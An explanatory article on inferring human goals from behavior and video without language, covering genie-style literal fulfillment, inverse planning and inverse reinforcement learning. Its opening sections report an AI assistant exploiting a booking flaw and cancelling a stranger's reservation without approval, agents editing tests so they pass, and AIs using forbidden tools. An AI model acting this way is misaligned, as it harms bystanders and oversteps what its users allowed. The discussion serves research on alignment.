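# Inferring human goals from behavior and video without language

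## Literal wishes and the question of learning without language

Goal inference is the task of using a person's actions to work out what they want. People do it all day, mostly without noticing, as when they see a man patting his pockets outside a front door and realize he is looking for his keys. Researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics and psychology have built programs that attempt this, some using tidy records of a person's movements and others using raw video. A robot that could infer a person's goal could help without a long list of orders. The work also bears on an older worry that machines will do what people ask rather than what people mean.

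In August 2026, a man in Australia asked his AI assistant to get him into a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found a security flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. The man then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The booking system let customers cancel each other's reservations, so the assistant removed a stranger from the list. The man got what he asked for, but the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government agency that advises on cyber security, pointed out in a public notice that he had never explicitly approved the method and that the assistant could not undo it. The agency classified the episode as "specification gaming", the usual term for shortcuts that technically meet an objective but conflict with what the user intended.

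### Two ways to grant a wish badly

The broader term, *perverse literal fulfillment*, means satisfying the stated goal in a way that the person who set it would reject. An assistant that crashes or books the wrong gym doesn't qualify, because it hasn't met the goal. Security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan make the same distinction in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026). They exclude an AI that fetches second-quarter figures when someone wanted the third quarter's, and one that an outsider has tricked with planted instructions. They are interested in cases where the user and the machine are both trying to cooperate and the result still goes wrong.

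Better wording will not prevent it, because no speaker can list every caveat. Schneier and Raghavan borrow a joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is water in the refrigerator, is told yes, can't find it, and learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant. A friend who goes to get you coffee will not bring back a bag of raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger's hand, even though you ruled out neither.

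The friend with the beans misunderstood the request, while the friend with the stolen cup understood it but wronged someone to fulfill it. Schneier and Raghavan call the first kind of failure a "Dionysus" genie, after the god who gave King Midas his golden touch. It takes the words at face value and returns something nobody meant. Asked to deal with spam phone calls, it has the carrier change your number. They call the second kind a "golem" genie, after the clay guardian of Prague that protected its community past all reason. It delivers what was wanted but disregards the harm it does along the way. Asked for a ticket to a popular concert, it rents cloud servers to pose as millions of buyers and crowds everyone else out of the queue. The gym assistant was a golem. A single failure can also be of both kinds.

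The distinction matters because a machine needs different knowledge to avoid each mistake. Avoiding the misreading requires knowing what the person wants, while avoiding the trampling requires knowing the person's *unstated limits*, the conditions they want respected while a goal is pursued but do not mention. One such limit is that strangers' bookings should be left alone, which hardly anyone would think to say.

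The "Genie coefficient" is a proposed measure of how far an AI's actions stray from what a reasonable person would take the request to mean. Schneier and Raghavan would score the two kinds of genie both separately and together, judge an AI by its worst behavior rather than its best, and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also penalize an AI for stalling or asking too many clarifying questions, since it could otherwise get a perfect score by doing nothing. The test is still a design and has no results yet.

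### What language models seemed to settle

For decades, the worry was that a programmer had to give a machine its objective as a formula, and nobody could write a formula for "happiness" or "a clean kitchen" that did not go wrong somewhere. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly avoid this problem. They learn what words mean, and much of what people take for granted, from how people use words across an enormous amount of text. Developers then train them further on examples of requests handled well. A system asked how to get a coffee will not suggest buying a plantation, because it usually interprets requests correctly, including the parts that nobody spelled out.

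Raghavan and Schneier (2026) disagree, arguing in *AIs as Modern Genies* that the "vast unstated context" behind a request is still beyond AI. Their examples are a coding agent that edits the tests so that its software passes, and an insurance agent that clears a backlog of claims by denying them all. These examples are weak evidence about what AIs understand. An agent that edits the tests may accurately represent that nobody wanted that, and do it anyway. An earlier essay by Raghavan and Schneier mentions an experiment in which AIs under pressure used tools they had been told not to use. The rule was explicit, so a failure to guess unspoken context can't be the explanation. An AI can fail to infer what people want, or infer it and not act on it, and the gym case alone doesn't show which happened.

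Still, where language models do understand requests, they learned much of that from text. That raises the question of what happens to a system that learns from video and action instead, and investors are now putting a good deal of money into systems that rely more on such data. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes a growing number of researchers who see limits in text and are turning to "world models". Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who founded World Labs, says that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn that of space and time, such as how light falls on a surface or how objects respond to force. Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs, considers large language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A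 toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that AMI Labs has $1.03 billion behind it. Amazon joined the investment arms of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD in a €267 million round for another start-up, Odyssey ML, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). World Labs (2026) announced in September that it had signed an agreement to join AMD.

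None of this money is earmarked for training without language. A world model can learn from captions or take written instructions, and you can't tell from the label whether a given one does. But the direction is clear enough to justify revisiting the old worry that AI will take our wishes too literally, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that such failures will return.

### A corridor with a kettle and a fridge

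One household scene is enough to explain the few terms this argument uses. In it, a camera films a woman in a corridor seven paces long, with positions numbered 0 to 6. A kettle stands at position 0 and a fridge at position 6, and the woman is somewhere between them.

Her *goal* is the situation she is trying to bring about, such as having a cup of tea. The camera records her feet but not her goal.

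A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. At position 3, for example, her policy might be to step toward the kettle nine times in ten and toward the fridge one time in ten. Mathematicians write the probability of action *a* in situation *s* as π(*a* | *s*). A policy describes her actions but not her reasons for them.

A *reward function* assigns a number to situations or actions, higher for what she wants more. Suppose reaching the kettle is worth 10 to her, reaching the fridge is worth 8, each pace subtracts 1, and she will visit only one of them. From position 3, the kettle nets her 10 − 3 = 7 and the fridge 8 − 3 = 5, so she goes to the kettle. From position 5, the kettle nets 10 − 5 = 5 and the fridge 8 − 1 = 7, so she goes to the fridge. At position 4, the two tie at 6. She goes in opposite directions from different starting points under the same reward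 function because it includes how much she would give up for one thing over another, which a single goal does not.

The *planner* turns those numbers into steps. It takes a reward function *R* and produces a policy π, including any errors the planner makes, so π = *P*(*R*), where *P* is the planner. At position 3, a perfect planner's policy goes to the kettle every time. An imperfect planner with the same reward function might produce a policy that goes toward the fridge one time in ten. Anyone watching the corridor sees only π and has to guess both *R* and *P*.

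Inferring a person's goal is useful even when her policy already predicts what she does, because somebody may move the kettle. A machine that has copied only her policy will then walk to position 0 and find nothing there, while one that has inferred how much she valued the kettle can go looking for it.

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how a scene will develop, in some cases given an action. Shown the corridor, it might predict that the kettle will start to steam. LeCun's definition stresses the action. ABC News quotes him describing something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". If a person is in the scene, the model also has to predict what that person will do. If it correctly predicts that the woman will turn left at position 3, it has learned at least part of her policy, but it need not contain a number for how much she wants tea.

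Suppose there is also a household robot in the corridor, and a cat is asleep at position 2. The woman sits down beside the kettle and asks for something cold to drink. A robot of the Dionysus kind brings her a bottle of vinegar from the fridge. One of the golem kind brings lemonade but drives over the cat. It is easy to describe driving over the cat in her reward function, as an action with a large negative reward. It is harder to say how the robot would learn that reward, since she never thought to mention the action.

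### What counts as "without language"

A system is *without language* if its developers train it with no text, speech transcripts, word labels or text-trained components. They may use words afterwards to test it. The definition is this strict because if a system turns out to understand what people want, and its training data included the caption "woman making tea", nobody can tell whether it learned this from the video or the caption.

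A system trained with word labels therefore falls outside the definition. The standard example is CLIP, a model that learns by matching pictures to their captions. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) directly compares CLIP models trained on two billion captioned pictures from the web with other models, named Web-DINO, trained on the same pictures without the captions. Web-DINO meets the definition or comes very close to it. The only doubt is that its pictures came from a collection assembled for caption training.

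A model can still count as having learned without language if word labels are used only to test it. Fan and colleagues froze their finished models and used labels to train a simple classifier on top, to test whether the models' internal representations separated a thousand kinds of object. Because the models were frozen, the labels changed only the classifier. The largest Web-DINO model scored 86.5% and a large caption-trained model 86.4%. Research on video uses the same method to test whether a model's representations distinguish one human action from another.

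People most often misjudge whether a system learned without language when a language model is attached afterwards. Fan and colleagues also joined each frozen vision model to Meta's language model Llama-3, trained the connection and the language model together, and asked the combination questions about images. Meta's researchers did something similar with V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from video. The vision model still counts as having learned without language, because its weights never changed, but the combination does not. If researchers show the combination film of the corridor and ask what the woman wants, it may well answer "tea", but a language model could guess that from the word "kettle" alone. Such an answer is evidence about the video model only if the researchers have checked how the language model does without it.

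Ordinary footage is itself full of written language, such as shop signs, packaging and subtitles. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) found that a large enough model can learn from this text. They studied DINOv3, a family of models trained on images with no captions or labels. They printed each of about 1,500 words onto 96 photographs, subtracted the model's response to the same photographs with the lettering scrambled, and averaged the differences to get a list of numbers for each word. In the two largest models, 60% of country names had their own capital among the ten words with the most similar lists. This was about the same as for a CLIP model trained with captions (55%), and far above the under 1% expected by chance. In the smallest DINOv3 model, no country name had its capital among the ten.

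The effect was far weaker for synonyms, at 10% in the better of the two large models against roughly 70% for models trained on text, and the experiment did not test whole sentences. Gjølbye and colleagues also do not know where the word knowledge came from. The training images were mostly public Instagram posts, and text overlaid on them may have shown the models which words commonly occur together. They therefore distinguish training without language supervision from training without exposure to language. "No text" in the definition above has to mean no text supplied as text. A system that has only seen writing in its footage, such as on signs, still counts as without language, though the exposure should be recorded, because a stricter rule would disqualify almost any model trained on real-world footage.

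Fan and colleagues show how much that exposure can matter. They used a language-trained model to pick out the 1.3% of their pictures that showed charts, tables or documents, and trained a Web-DINO model on only those. Its score on questions about charts and written text rose from 26.8 to 40.4, above the 36.1 scored by a CLIP model of the same size. The model never received a caption, but a language-trained model chose all its training pictures, so on a strict reading it did not learn without language.

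Speech in the soundtrack raises a more serious version of the problem that signs do. Many video models avoid it because they train on silent frames. A model that also trains on the raw sound still meets the definition as worded, because it has received no transcript. But people on video talk about what they are doing. A cook who says "now I'm going to let this cool" has stated a goal, and a model that learned from a million such remarks would be poor evidence for what watching alone can teach. Silent footage with little writing in it provides the clearest evidence.

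### The argument in four premises

With the terms in place, the case for optimism can be put as an argument. Suppose a system learned about people only by watching them. It would nonetheless avoid perverse literal fulfillment, because:

1. Behavior can single out what people want.
2. It also reveals their unstated limits.
3. A system trained on perception alone would learn both.
4. It would act on what it learned.

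The argument needs all four premises, which are claims about different things. Premises 1 and 2 concern the evidence, so their truth doesn't depend on which machine is watching. Premise 1 is that an ideal observer with endless film of the corridor could work out that the woman wants tea, and not just hot water, the walk, or to get away from the fridge. If this is false, a machine would probably get her goal wrong and bring vinegar. Premise 2 is that the observer could also learn from the film how she feels about the cat, and what else she would object to, including many things that may never happen on camera. If this is false, a machine would probably bring lemonade but injure the cat.

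Premise 3 concerns what the learner extracts from the evidence. Video may contain information that a particular training method never picks up. A world model learns by predicting what comes next, and experiments are needed to determine whether this leads it to represent people's goals and limits or only how their legs usually move.

Premise 4 is about what the system does with its knowledge. A robot could predict very accurately that the woman will shout when it reaches position 2, and still keep rolling. The prediction is part of its world model, but the robot chooses its path using its reward function, or whatever plays that part in it. The prediction affects the path only if something in the design gives weight to what she wants.

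## Inferring a goal by assuming that people plan

If the woman in the corridor walks toward the kettle and away from the fridge, she probably doesn't want anything from the fridge. This inference assumes that she is heading somewhere and is fairly good at getting there. *Inverse planning* makes the same assumption and infers a goal by calculating which goal would make the observed actions sensible. In psychology, a long line of work on the idea began with *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), which compares it to vision. A graphics program computes an image from a scene, while someone looking at the image has to work back to the scene. Similarly, a planner computes actions from a goal, and an observer has to work back to the goal.

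### The calculation, step by step

If the corridor is two steps longer, the woman stands in the middle, with the kettle four steps to her left and the fridge four steps to her right. She can step left or right, and each step carries a penalty of 1 until she reaches her goal.

The inference starts with a list of the goals she might have, each given a probability before she moves. Here the goals are the kettle and the fridge, at 50% each. These starting probabilities are the *prior*.

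We then calculate how good each action would be for each goal. Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* if her goal is *g* and she takes the shortest route afterwards. Each step counts as −1. If she wants the kettle, a step left leaves three more to take, so its value is −4, and a step right leaves five more, so its value is −6. If she wants the fridge, the two values swap.

Then turn these values into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula, also known as softmax:

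P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β · Q_g(s, a))

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". You compute the exponential for each action, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably she chooses the better action. When β is zero, she steps at random, and at high values she almost never takes the worse step. With β = 1, a woman who wants the kettle steps left 88% of the time and right 12% of the time. The formula is an imperfect planner, as described in the last section.

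Finally, watch her take a step and apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(g | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, g) · P(g)

Suppose she steps left. The kettle's 50% prior times the 88% likelihood of that step is 44%, and the fridge's 50% prior times its 12% likelihood is 6%. These add up to 50%, so the kettle's probability is now 44/50, or 88%. If she takes another step, that 88% becomes the new prior and the calculation repeats.

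| What the camera has seen | Probability of kettle, β = 1 | Probability of kettle, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| One step left | 88% | 62% |
| Two steps left | 98% | 73% |
| Two steps left, then one right | 88% | 62% |

From the same two steps, an observer can be nearly certain of a careful walker's goal but can make only a decent guess at a careless walker's. An observer who assumes the wrong β will be overconfident or underconfident, even with the right list of goals.

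How much she wants the tea cancels out of the calculation because it would add the same amount to the value of both steps. The observer can therefore infer from her steps what she wants but not how much. To learn that, the observer would have to see her give something up for it. In the last row of the table, a step right exactly cancels a step left. That makes sense if people's mistakes are momentary slips, but much less sense if she turned around because she had forgotten her cup.

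### How closely the method matches human judgments

Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in this way by showing 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. They told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a different goal. Each animation paused before the dot arrived, and participants rated how likely each letter was to be its goal. The 99 clips differed in the dot's path, the position of C, and whether the wall in the middle had a gap.

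When a dot went around a solid wall, its path fit goals A and B about equally well. When it went around a wall with a gap, people thought B was less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. Inverse planning gives this result without a special rule for gaps, since the gap shortens the route to B.

The simplest version of the model, in which each dot has one fixed goal, had a correlation of 0.82 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A version that allowed the dot to change goals reached 0.97, but a rule of thumb based only on the dot's latest movement reached 0.96. The two scores were close because the dot was simply heading toward its goal in most of the clips, and any sensible method would have got those right. The methods are easier to tell apart in clips where the latest step suited A and B equally. In those clips, people who had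 seen the dot ignore the gap still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The changing-goal model predicted this, while the rule of thumb rated A and B about equally likely.

The models' performance differed more in two further experiments. In one, 16 participants saw a whole path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The changing-goal model correlated with their judgments at 0.95, and the fixed-goal model at 0.57. In the other, 23 participants watched a dot make up to four trips to the same place and then predicted its route from a new starting point. If the dot had repeatedly detoured through one particular empty square, people expected it to do so again. A model that allowed for a stop along the way correlated with their predictions at 0.96, while the fixed-goal model did no better than chance.

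In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model matched people best with β at 0.5, and the changing-goal model with β at 2, even though both were describing the same dots. The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as a mistake, so it had to assume that the walker made more mistakes. A low β may therefore mean that someone is careless, or that the modeler's assumptions about her possible goals are too simple.

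The correlations also measure how closely the model agrees with human viewers. The dots had no goals beyond those the experimenters gave them, so the results support a claim about how people interpret behavior. They don't establish whether those interpretations are correct for real people.

### When the person is mistaken about the world

Suppose the woman walks to an empty shelf. Most people would guess that she wants a cup and thinks there is one on the shelf. An observer who considers only goals has to conclude that she wanted to visit an empty shelf or was walking at random.

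To make that inference, the method needs a list of pairs, each with a possible goal and a possible belief. It then calculates the value of each step from the belief, even if the belief is false. If she wants a cup and believes it is on the shelf, walking there is a good plan. The method also has to track what she can see, because her belief will change when the shelf comes into view. If she sees that the cup isn't there and turns around, it becomes even more likely that she wanted the cup.

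Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, built a model of this kind and tested it with stories about food trucks. In one story, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, use the area, but it has only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, while a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this say that he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck. Because he walked farther for a chance of finding it, they infer that he wanted something that never appears on the screen.

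The model reproduces this answer. It assumes that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, revises his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and chooses his steps by the Boltzmann formula. In the first experiment, 16 participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. The model's correlation with their average ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When Baker and colleagues removed the possibility of false belief, the model became worse at predicting the desire ratings as well as the belief ratings, with correlations of 0.72 and about zero. When they instead removed the penalty for walking, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.10.

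The evidence on beliefs is less clear than these comparisons suggest. A rule based only on the direction of movement, with ten weights fitted to the participants' answers, matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model (0.77), though it did worse on desires (0.62). The analysis also left out five scenarios in which the walker's path made no sense for a rational agent, where one would expect the assumption of rationality to work poorly.

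The second experiment is more convincing, because the model wasn't designed for it. 176 participants saw a walker's path but not the food carts he was looking at, and had to work out which cart was where. They knew his order of preference and that some carts might be closed. If he looked into one hall, then another, and went back to the first, his favorite was probably in the second hall and closed. The full model correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for a movement rule with 48 fitted weights.

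All of this concerns simple beliefs about where things are. Adults also attribute beliefs that are hard to state without language, such as Baker and colleagues' example of a man's belief that the morning star is far less beautiful than a woman wants him to think she is. They leave open whether the method can extend to such beliefs. They also suggest that people may assume others are rational when they aren't. A model could then match human observers perfectly and share their mistakes.

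### Plans that fail or get abandoned

The Boltzmann formula treats errors as random slips in individual actions, but people make many errors earlier, when they plan. For example, someone drives to the shop, discovers that her wallet is at home, and drives back. Every turn she made was right for the plan she had, but she hadn't planned as far ahead as paying.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) took this as its starting point and introduced Sequential Inverse Plan Search, or SIPS. SIPS assumes that a person plans ahead for a limited and somewhat random amount of time, follows the resulting partial plan, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. The observing program keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After each action, the program gives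 more weight to the guesses that fit, drops the poor ones, and extends a plan only if the person has reached the end of it. This saves a lot of computation because the program never has to work out the best action for every goal in every situation.

One of the test worlds was a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three colored gems. In one run, the player uses its only key on the first of the doors between it and the blue gem, and is then permanently stuck. SIPS infers that the player wanted the blue gem. An older method that assumes goals are always achievable could not explain this run. In another run, the player sets off with one key, then turns back for a second. The Boltzmann-based method that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used for comparison kept favoring the wrong gem even after this, because it treats undoing a step as a fairly likely slip. In a pilot study, eight people judged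 ten such runs. Their average answers correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann method, even though the Boltzmann method had been given the full paths in advance.

Which method was more accurate depended on the world. Three quarters of the way through a run, SIPS ranked the true goal first 74% of the time in the gem maze and 87% of the time in a computer-security world with 20 possible goals. The ordinary Boltzmann method scored 33% and 5%, the same as guessing, because its calculations did not finish in those larger worlds. In a small taxi world, where its calculations did finish, it scored 92% and SIPS scored 67%. The main advantage of SIPS was therefore speed. In the gem maze, SIPS took less than a second per step on average, while the ordinary Boltzmann method took more than two and a half minutes.

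SIPS had an advantage on most of the imperfect runs because they came from the same model of a short-sighted planner that it assumes. It did about as well on runs by five human players, scoring 79% in the gem maze and 73% in a game of spelling words with blocks. The sample is small, but it provides some of the only evidence here about the goals of actual humans. A program that handles limited foresight may still misread errors that people make consistently.

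Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also studied failure for a practical reason. A machine that treats every outcome as intended will infer that the stuck player wanted to be stuck, and if it then tries to help, it will help with the wrong goal.

### A network trained on the right answers

In all of these methods, a person specifies how people plan, and a computer uses that description to work backward from behavior to goals. A neural network can instead learn the connection between movements and goals from examples. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tries this in a simulated neighborhood with 24 destinations, four in each of six categories of desire, such as getting food or attending class.

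Each simulated walker has lasting preferences and a set of beliefs about which places are open. Every place is open, so any belief that a place has closed is false. On each walk, the simulator picks a category of place according to the walker's preferences, then picks a destination in that category that she believes is open, and sends her there by roughly the shortest path.

The network receives ten of the walker's other walks, five recent walks, and the completed part of her current walk. It estimates her preferences from the ten walks. To estimate her beliefs, it compares those ten with the recent walks, because someone who has stopped going to her favorite café may think it has closed. A final stage uses these two estimates and the current path to predict where she is going. Since this stage gets no other information about her history, the researchers can alter an estimate by hand and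 see how the prediction changes.

The network was trained on 2,040 walks by 15 walkers. The table shows the percentage of first guesses that were correct when the same walkers held combinations of false beliefs that were not in the training data. Random guessing would be correct about 4% of the time.

| Method | 25% of walk seen | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inverse planning | 24.8 | 34.0 | 48.3 | 94.4 |
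| Network of Doering and colleagues | 19.4 | 34.4 | 47.9 | 51.9 |
| Similar network, final stage not restricted to the estimates | 16.3 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 43.6 |
| Network given the current path only | 12.5 | 25.8 | 40.4 | 42.5 |
| Guess from past visits only | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Doering and colleagues treat the Bayesian method as an approximate ceiling because its formula closely matches the way the simulator moves people. The network had to learn how people move, yet it did about as well from the middle of the walk until near the end. With familiar combinations of beliefs, it was slightly ahead at the halfway point, 36.3% to 34.8%. On walkers it had not seen before, it was behind, 36.1% to 40.4%. The large gap at the end arises partly because the network averages over all the steps in the path, so the last step, which reveals the answer, counts for little.

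The network inferred desires much better than beliefs. It classified 76% of belief entries correctly, but walkers believed most places were open, so that accuracy is not very informative. For places that walkers wrongly believed were closed, its F1 score, which combines the share of these places it found with the share of its detections that were correct, was 33%. A version that did not estimate beliefs predicted destinations about as well.

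The interventions gave similar results. When the researchers, halfway through a walk, swapped a walker's estimated desires for those typical of another category, the predicted probability of destinations in that category rose by about 15 percentage points. It rose by 34 points when they set the desires entirely to the new category. When they changed the belief estimate to mark her destination as closed, its predicted probability fell by only 1.5 points for familiar walkers and 2.4 for new ones. Walkers in the simulator never set out for a place they think is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero. The effect for familiar walkers became borderline once the analysis allowed for repeated walks by the same individual.

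A stricter test compared the network's altered prediction with the destination the simulator would give for a walker whose mind had changed in that way. The two matched 6% to 22% of the time, and the simulator's destination was among the network's top five predictions 33% to 47% of the time. The network did better than chance, but it was far from reliable at predicting what someone would do if she thought differently.

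How the network was trained matters more than any of these scores. For every training walk, the simulator supplied the walker's true preferences, beliefs and destination, none of which come with film of real people. The network read no text, but these labels served much the same purpose as captions do for an image model, because they specified which distinctions to draw and showed when the network had drawn them correctly. Doering and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that behavior alone would have been enough. They used a simulator because, without the true answers, nobody could distinguish a network that infers beliefs from one that detects some habit that tends to accompany them. For real data, they suggest substitutes for the labels, such as treating the places people visit as evidence of desire and route changes after a closure is publicly announced as evidence of belief.

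### Who supplies the goals and the scene

The corridor example began with a list of two goals, and every result since then has also depended on a list. The maze experiments marked the goals with letters. SIPS had at most 20 possible goals, and the network had 24. Using a list saves time, but it also limits the answer, because Bayes' rule divides probability only among the goals listed.

Suppose there is a phone next to the kettle and the woman is going to make a call. If only the kettle and the fridge are on the list, two steps to the left still make the kettle 98% likely, and more film would only push this wrong estimate higher. If the phone is on the list from the start, with equal priors, the same two steps correctly give the kettle and the phone just under 50% each.

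A designer could add "something else" to the list of goals and assume that a person with an unknown goal steps left or right at random. After two steps left, the probability would then be 75% for the kettle and 24% for "something else". This helps when none of the other goals explains a person's behavior. It doesn't help with the phone, because each further step toward the phone is also the best possible step toward the kettle, so the probability of "something else" keeps falling.

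A longer list of possible goals needs a better prior, meaning that someone has to supply more knowledge about which goals people tend to have, as well as the list itself. The model that allowed for stops along the way extended the list on a small scale by treating any square of the maze as a possible stop. But a long enough series of stops can explain any path, including one that somebody took by accident. Baker and colleagues therefore gave complicated goals a lower prior, so that one odd turn is treated as noise, while the same detour from several starting points is treated as intentional.

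The programmer also supplies the scene. In the food-truck experiments, this included the walls, the penalty for each step and the lines of sight. SIPS works on a list of facts about its world, such as whether the player has a certain gem, and Doering's network gets map coordinates. None of these systems starts with pixels. Programmers even build in the assumption that people act for their own purposes and not for the observer. The software in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) violates that assumption. It picks a cartoon character's movements for the impression they will make on an inverse planner, and it can make a hostile robot look helpful for the first half of a scene. A person who knows that a machine is inferring her goals from her movements could mislead it in the same way.

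Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) criticize these models more generally in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*. Each model describes one kind of agent doing one kind of task, such as a student choosing a food truck. None is a theory of how minds work, just as no circuit diagram is the theory of electromagnetism. People seem to have something more general that lets them build a new model for each situation, with any number of characters who may have beliefs about one another's beliefs.

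Their candidate for the general theory is a small programming language called memo, with built-in terms such as "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses". In one example, Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he has gone to. In an ordinary language for probability models, a programmer can easily write a program in which Zoe picks the bar that Ali is in, and the result will be that they are almost certain to meet. The equivalent program won't run in memo, because Zoe's choice would depend on something she doesn't know. The rule that people act on what they believe is part of the language, so programmers don't have to remember it each time.

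This solves a different problem from that of the missing phone, because the programmer in the example still has to write down which bars exist, how good they are and how far away they are. Chandra and colleagues deliberately keep such facts out of the theory of mind, which they want to contain only knowledge about minds and to draw on other knowledge for facts such as that people can't walk through walls. A machine equipped with memo would have a general model of how desires work, but would still need to find out what a person in this corridor could want.

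A more direct approach is to generate goals from parts. Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, treat desires as things that can be combined. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise proposed writing goals as grammars or programs, which can produce infinitely many goals from a finite set of rules. Such a grammar doesn't require a language model, since its rules can combine places and objects as easily as words. For example, four places in the corridor give 40 different errands of up to three stops with no repeats. Doering and colleagues mention, but have not tried, learning new categories of desire from the data when the existing ones fit badly. With either approach, the programmer doesn't have to list every goal, but a grammar can only combine the parts it has. One that contains only trips to the kettle, the fridge, the phone and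 the door cannot express the goal of getting out of a draft.

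## Learning what people value from demonstrations

A person walking to the kettle also cares about getting there quickly and keeping her feet dry. A reward function can represent such preferences, unlike a list of destinations. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means estimating a reward function from *demonstrations*, which are recorded examples of someone carrying out a task. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with a reward function and finds a policy that earns high reward, usually by trial and error.

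*Behavioral cloning* is simpler because it does not infer a reward function. A programmer trains a network to output the action the demonstrator took in each situation, and the network becomes the machine's policy.

### Copying a detour

Suppose the fridge has leaked. The straight route to the kettle takes four steps and crosses the puddle, while the dry route around it takes six. On ten trips, the woman walks around the puddle nine times and through it once. Then somebody mops the floor.

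Once the puddle is gone, a clone trained on those trips will probably keep going around the spot, because all its examples come from a wet floor, where people went around nine times in ten. A machine that has estimated a small penalty for each step and a larger one for the puddle can plan again without the puddle, and will go straight. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) makes the same point about driving. Repeating an expert's exact path along a highway would not work, because the traffic is different every time.

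"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proposes that a machine learn the reward function from demonstrations because the function is hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed they could specify exactly how to weigh speed against following distance, lane changes and other factors.

Inverse reinforcement learning avoids the clone's mistake only if its reward function can represent her real reason for going around the puddle. The classic methods build reward functions from *features*, measurable properties of a situation such as whether there is a puddle underfoot. If the programmer's list includes the window but not the puddle, and her detour passes the window, the best available explanation is that she likes the view, so the robot will take the detour even when the floor is dry.

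### Rewards that would explain her choices

Ng and Russell (2000) formally introduced the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They started from a policy and asked which reward functions would make it optimal, meaning that no other policy would earn more. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their test in a few lines. For every situation *s* and every alternative action *a*:

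Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here π(s) is the action she takes in *s*, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action *a* leads to situation s′, and V(s′) is the total reward she can expect from s′ onward. Σ sums over all the situations that might come next. The formula means that her action must lead to at least as much expected reward as any other action would. It omits the reward for *s* because she gets that whatever she does next.

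A reward function of zero everywhere passes this test, as do many others. The test also doesn't allow for mistakes. The woman avoided the puddle nine times in ten, which suggests that she considers it worse than two extra steps. But if each step has a reward of -1 and both of her routes have to be optimal, the routes must have the same total reward, so the puddle must be exactly as bad as two extra steps.

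Abbeel and Ng don't require the demonstrator to be perfect. They assume that the reward in a situation *s* is a weighted sum of its features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features and *w* lists their weights. The reward a policy earns on average then depends only on its *feature counts*, the average amount of each feature it collects. (Later steps count for slightly less, which makes little difference here.) The woman's ten trips averaged 5.8 steps and 0.1 puddles. A robot with the same averages would earn as much as she does whatever the weights are, so it can do as well as she does by her own standards without knowing them.

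In each round, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds the feature weights under which the demonstrator's feature counts score higher, by the widest margin, than those of every policy found so far. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator more than a tiny advantage. The result can be a mixture of policies, with one picked at random, according to set probabilities, before each trip. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features but not on the number of possible situations.

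They also acknowledge that the weights may not be the expert's real ones. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that wrong weights are harmless for imitation if they produce the right behavior, but finding out what someone wants requires the right weights. Matching feature counts also reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes, so if she accidentally splashes through one puddle in ten, the robot will too.

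The guarantee also depends on the list of features. If the true reward includes something that the features don't measure, the robot's possible loss grows in proportion to how much that thing can matter. Omitting a squeaky floorboard is a minor worry, but omitting a sleeping cat leaves the guarantee with very little value.

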